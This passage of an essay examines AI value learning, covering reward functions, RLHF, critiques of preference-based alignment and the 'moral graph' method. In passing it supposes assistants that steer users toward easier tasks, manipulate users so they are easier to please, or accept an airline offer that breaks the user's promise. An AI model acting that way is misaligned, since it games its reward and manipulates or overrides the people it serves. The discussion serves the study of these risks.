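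Sobel and Rosati give reason to doubt that anyone could know every life from within and still be enough like one particular person to speak for her. A person therefore can't detach herself from all her values at once by deferring to an idealised self, and she would in any case use her present values to choose which idealised self to obey. These objections don't rule out Lonnie-Plus, or questioning one value by using other values. The altruist can still find out how her friends have treated their families since they read the novel. The egoists would be right to say that she was judging the book by her altruism, but she has no neutral version of herself to ask.

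## What AI value learning assumes about the people it learns from

Value learning means any method by which an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour, comparisons or statements. Developers want such methods because nobody can write down in advance everything that matters to the people a system will serve. Yudkowsky's proposal left an AI to work out what people would value if they were wiser, but most research on value learning starts from the choices people actually make, which are easier to observe. To infer values from those choices, developers have to begin with a theory of how people's values affect what they choose.

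### From choices to numbers

The usual theory gives each person a reward function, which assigns a number to every action she could take in every situation. The more she values an action, the higher its number. People do not always take the action with the highest number, because they get tired or press the wrong button, so researchers add some randomness. In the most common version, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critical review of the field, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the value she expects from it. With two options, A and B, this gives:

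P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If it is zero, she picks each option half the time, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the better one. When β is 1, she chooses A 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 more than B, and 98 per cent of the time if it is worth 4 more.

A value-learning system runs this calculation backwards. If she chooses A 88 times out of 100, it infers that β times the difference in value is about 2. That product could come from a mild preference and careful choices or from a strong preference and careless ones. Her choices don't even show which option she prefers, because every probability stays the same if β and all her values change sign. A woman who reliably picks what she wants most therefore makes the same choices as one with the opposite values who reliably picks what she wants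 least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the second possibility. Developers have to assume that people are fairly sensible before a system can learn anything from their choices.

Chatbot developers have used the same model on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a language model, a program trained to continue text, and say which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

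### The price of a promise

Suppose a woman has promised to sit with her neighbour the evening after his operation. A colleague who badly needs someone to cover his shift offers her $100 to break the promise, then $1,000, then $10,000, and she refuses each time.

One model measures everything she cares about in money. It assumes that keeping the promise is worth some fixed sum to her, and that she will accept any offer above it. Before observing her choices, the system assigns equal probability to seven tenfold bands for this sum, from $1–$10 up to $1 million–$10 million. If we ignore random mistakes, her refusals rule out the lowest four bands. Two of the remaining three lie below $1 million, so the system gives a two-thirds probability that she would accept $1 million.

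Another model treats her refusal as part of keeping faith with her neighbour. Money would be a reason for her to work on a free evening, but not a reason to let him down. This model predicts that she would refuse $1 million too.

Her choices fit both models, since a woman whose price was $50,000 would also have refused all three offers. A system that began with equal confidence in the two models would now give the second a probability of 70 per cent, because the first gave her a four in seven chance of having accepted by now. It would put the probability of her taking $1 million at 20 per cent. But if the designers had included only the first model, the system would continue to assume that she had a price, however many small bribes she refused.

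The single scale is only part of the problem with the first model, since a single scale could represent the man who would refuse any bribe to betray his friend's secret. The prediction about $1 million also depends on how much the designers assumed each extra dollar would matter to her.

Asking her a better question might help more than making a fourth offer. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that there are infinitely many comparisons a researcher could ask someone to make. To find out whether she has integrity, the researcher has to ask about the right ones, such as whether she would tell the truth when a lie would be kinder or keep a promise under pressure. A researcher who knows to ask about these already has an idea of what integrity is.

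Promises also cause a more technical problem. A standard reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. If the description of the evening omits her promise, staying at home gets the same score whether or not her neighbour is waiting for her. The designers can add the promise to the description, but only if they think of it. A more general utility function can score her whole history at once, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that this allows too many explanations of the same behaviour. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples better, or may value only that exact sequence of purchases.

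### Where the detached chooser comes in

This mathematics does not require people to stand outside their values and choose them, just as a supermarket does not need a theory of the self to forecast how many oranges its customers will buy. The formula predicts choices from numbers, and it may work equally well whether a person chose her values, inherited them or believes that God gave them to her.

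The critique becomes relevant when developers treat the fitted numbers as a description of what a person values and build a system to maximise them. They usually also assume that her values will stay the same while the system acts on them, that all her values fit on one scale, and that finding out her values does not change them.

The woman with the promise may not satisfy any of these assumptions. Sitting with her neighbour may teach her to care about him more than she did when she offered. She may refuse to measure time with him and the colleague's money on a single scale. Being asked to name her price may offend her or get her used to the idea that her promises have one.

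Under these assumptions, the person resembles the consumer described by Stigler and Becker, whose tastes are stable and given. She is not the self that Sandel found in Rawls, because nobody has assumed that she chose her values. But her values are still separate from her in the sense that matters to the critics. The system can measure them, and its design makes no allowance for her revising them or minding how it uses them.

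These assumptions may do little harm if the system only helps her buy groceries, but they matter much more if it runs her diary. Suppose an airline offers compensation to passengers who take a later flight, and her assistant accepts on her behalf because the sum exceeds its estimate of what the promise is worth to her. It would have served her preferences as it understood them, but she would have to explain to her neighbour why she broke her promise.

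### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They divide the approach into four theses and think most methods assume at least two.

The first assumption is that people act roughly as if they were satisfying their preferences as much as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's mistakes are often systematic rather than random. For example, describing the same options differently can change which one people choose. They suggest explaining such mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention, so that a system can infer what a person was trying to do even when she failed.

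They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. A user's preference between two answers ranks them but does not include her reason, which may be that the one she preferred was honest. A system that lacks the concept of honesty will have difficulty predicting what she would prefer in an unfamiliar case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates her options under separate concepts, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she is willing to, and then decides. The woman with the promise might judge that one evening would be faithful and the other lucrative, and decide without weighing these judgments against each other. They offer the model as a direction for research and have not tested it.

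According to the second thesis, being rational means maximising expected utility, so researchers should expect advanced AI systems to do this or should design them to. The usual argument is that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited. For example, if the woman who could not rank a cellist's post against medical school held the post with its extra $500, she might swap it for the place at medical school, and then swap that for the post without the $500, which is worse than what she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and by Petersen showing that an agent can leave some options unranked without being exploited in this way, as long as it refuses any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

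This matters for design because an assistant with a complete ranking might try to influence which tasks it gets. If it adds up its rewards across tasks, it could gain by persuading its user to set easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that do their best at each task but have no preference about which task they receive, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale. They also note that expected utility theory does not explain why anyone should value human lives, since it deals mainly with how to pursue the preferences one already has.

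The third thesis is that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences. But her preferences may change. If they change because she learns something, the system can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. This does not help if she has taken up a new way of life or got used to oppressive conditions, because neither her old preferences nor her new ones are then simply the informed ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention dividing a person into selves at different times and weighting each self's preferences, but this brings back the problem of who sets the weights.

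Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with the standards of its role, and a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what its user values. When she faces a hard choice, it gives her information without pretending to know which option is better. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm other people. They argue that existing methods already work this way to some extent, because the people who compare a chatbot's answers are usually judging which is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like for themselves.

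The last thesis extends preference satisfaction to everyone. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every person and the system meet the conditions of expected utility theory, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The proof also assumes that everyone has the same factual beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have complete utility functions, or that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's without making further value judgements. They add that a majority of raters may fail to notice an insult that hurts only a minority, and that few companies or governments have an incentive to build a system that serves everyone equally. They would rather have the people affected by each kind of system negotiate the standards it must meet.

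Role-based standards leave room for things that preferences omit, but a person can fill a role well and still do wrong, so someone has to judge the role itself. Stevens did wrong in this way when he dismissed the two maids. Negotiation would help by giving the maids a say. But people would bring their disagreements about the highest goods into the negotiation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may not actually agree. One of their fallbacks is to use the standards people would agree on hypothetically. To work those out, someone has to decide how the imaginary negotiators reason, which is the same difficulty Carlsmith found in choosing an idealised self.

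### What the research literature assumes

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common these assumptions are by reading 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9 per cent treated principles as the basis of values.

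The study's annotators gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 84 per cent of the time on whether it used utility maximisation. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as static, which is the question that matters most to the critics of the detached chooser. The study's finding that 53 per cent of the papers did treat values as static is therefore not very reliable.

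The sampling probably made preferences look more dominant than they are. Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential ones, at least three of which were about learning from human comparisons. Papers with a different starting point were less likely to be included.

Smart and colleagues also infer too much from the methods. They say that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to believing, among other things, that values are individual and static, and that they maximise a utility function. A researcher can use these assumptions as a convenient approximation without believing them. Smart and colleagues themselves quote Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 with human feedback in 2022 and wrote that they had aligned it with the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their own raters and researchers, "rather than any broader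 notion of 'human values'".

The sample ends in 2024, so it can't show how companies train their models in 2026. Even before then, developers used more than comparisons by human raters. In some of the papers, language models did the judging because human raters are slow and expensive. Companies have also written their principles in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues discuss two examples, Anthropic's constitution for its models and OpenAI's Model Spec.

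Written principles can include the reasons that a ranking leaves out, but Edelman and colleagues think they give too little guidance on their own. For example, when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that he learns the material, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to him. Edelman and colleagues say that the system has to interpret "helpful" from scratch in each new case. This seems exaggerated, since a model that has read a lot about teaching may well have learned what help means there, much as an apprentice does. Checking what the model has learned is harder, though, which is a good reason to want something more explicit.

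### Value cards and the moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) draws directly on Taylor and defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone looking for a restaurant where she can get to know an old friend again will want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something she cherishes, so only that one counts as a value.

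To make this precise enough for a machine, they ask what people pay attention to when choosing. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to together in some kind of situation, and regards attending to as part of living well. Murdoch would have recognised the emphasis on attention, but she was interested in whether M saw her daughter-in-law justly, and a list of what M looked at would not show that.

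They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, for a process with two main steps.

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices she had made herself and what she had paid attention to. It then summarised her value on a card, which she could correct.
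2. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the situation in which it applied.

The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows meant to record transitions like Pete's. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. A value gains more from an arrow if the value at the other end ranks highly.

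After a median of 15 minutes, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their value had a fair place in the graph, including people whose value had not come first. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Two comparison groups of 300 people, who voted on each other's written statements on a platform called Pol.is, gave lower ratings on the same questions.

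The method may also give more weight to relevant experience than voting does. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of these interviews. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one value expressed by about thirteen people.

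High approval shows that participants found the process fair, which matters for a system many people will use. It is weaker evidence that the cards captured their values, as one interview shows. A Christian woman began by saying that abortion was murder. After some questions about her life, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She agreed, provided the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion would violate her own faith. The chatbot told her that the card was personal to her and would not guide its conversations with everyone, and she eventually accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians".

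The chatbot's assurance is hard to reconcile with the project's purpose, which was to collect values for training a model that many different people would use. The card also changed her claim that one religion was true into a description of loyalty to whatever religion a person happens to have. The chatbot treated her faith as a personal choice, and Sandel had criticized American judges for treating religion this way. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because it got past a slogan to the woman's underlying values. But her opening statement may have been a slogan, a strong evaluation or both, and she might not have accepted the card if the chatbot had told her how the researchers hoped to use it.

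Participants' approval is also weak evidence that the values at the top of the graph are wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one, a narrator worn out from trying to be disciplined discovers astronomy and finds that curiosity is a better motive. One could just as easily write about a girl who flits between five instruments until she learns to practise one of them. If participants also agreed that she had become wiser, their approval of the first story would reflect how it was written more than the relative merits of discipline and curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people and that they do not yet know by how much.

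Taylor's own test is also harder to pass. Pete had made the change himself, whereas the participants judged an imaginary person's change from a paragraph, after a short conversation with a chatbot. All the participants were American. The researchers had also not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody knew whether people would like how such a model behaved.

### Systems that change what they measure

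Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left the interview with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. If so, the interview changed the participants as well as measuring their values, as Taylor would expect of any attempt to articulate them. The change may be a benefit, but it makes the participants' approval harder to interpret, because the chatbot helped to form the views it was recording.

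The same problem grows when someone uses an assistant every day. Edelman and colleagues note that after a long conversation it is hard to separate what a user would have said for herself from what the system suggested and she accepted. If she is satisfied, the system may have understood her well, or it may have subtly manipulated her. In their example, a user says she wants to live healthily, and the assistant asks what she cares about instead of setting targets for her blood tests. Her answer may turn out to be vitality and joy in being active. But she might have been quite happy with the blood tests, and have said "vitality" because it sounded like the better answer.

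A system that earns a high score when its user approves can raise the score by serving her better or by making her easier to please. If its designers assumed that her values were fixed, the system cannot represent the difference. Suppose she joined a social network to stay close to her cousins, and after a year she spends her evenings watching strangers argue. A system that learns only from her clicks may conclude that she wants more arguments. Edelman and colleagues add that companies can make such errors worse by replacing her wish for companionship with a count of daily users, and then with revenue.

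Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that avoiding this would require a way to tell legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones, and that it is not obvious how to do so. Edelman and colleagues suggest asking whether the new value corrects something the old one left out, or explains how two values fit together. For example, respect for a listener may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. This is Taylor's idea of a transition again. But a system that had persuaded its user could easily supply her with such an explanation, just as the recruit to the cult could say what his old life had left out.

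She would be better protected if she could also see and correct the system's model of her values, and if she kept friends who did not use the system. Edelman and colleagues propose representing values in a form that users can inspect and contest, but they admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical. Their paper does not independently support the earlier ones, because Edelman, Klingefjord, Lowe and Zhi-Xuan are among its core contributors.

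### The case for preferences

Preference methods have practical advantages that their critics largely concede. People can compare two answers quickly, even when they could not explain their choice or write a good answer themselves. A reward function is compact, and a computer can apply it to cases nobody has rated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that these methods can be appropriate for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They think a poorly learned reward function does less damage when the system using it can act only within the task.

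Preferences can also include more context than the critics' examples suggest. If a designer lets the value of a payment depend on whether accepting it would break a promise, a reward function can represent the woman's refusal. Developers can also keep separate scores for honesty, kindness and other qualities and combine them differently in different situations. A system can remain uncertain about what its user wants, which gives it a reason to ask her before it gives up her seat on the plane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system with context-dependent rewards may still try to steer its user into the contexts that give it the highest reward. But with these improvements, someone can reject the money-scale model of the woman's promise without giving up reward functions.

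The defence of preference methods that matters most to this dispute is political, because these methods seem to avoid appointing anyone to decide what is worthy. If people disagree about the highest goods, a company that trains its system on "wiser" values may end up correcting its users. The Christian woman might prefer a system that served her stated wishes to one that had learned from a majority of strangers to treat her value as an early stage of theirs. A liberal could add that people need room to find out for themselves that they were wrong, as Kymlicka argued, and that a machine that talks to millions of people shouldn't settle the question for them.

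Developers who train AI on people's preferences still make some value judgements themselves. They choose the raters, write their instructions and decide what to do when they disagree. Counting all preferences equally also gives a user's late-night clicks as much weight as her wish to see her cousins. Economists and philosophers have tried to exclude preferences that result from addiction or ignorance, but Edelman and colleagues reply that this requires deciding what counts as addiction or as being well informed, and that the preferences themselves do not settle this.

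The designers of the moral graph also had to make such judgements. They decided that a value was something people attend to, not a slogan, and that a majority could say which of two values was wiser. Their decisions are easier to examine than the millions of numbers inside a reward model, because anyone can read the cards and follow the arrows back to the people who wrote them. A reader who does so can discover that the woman who objected to "Religious Adherence" never agreed to it for anyone but Christians.
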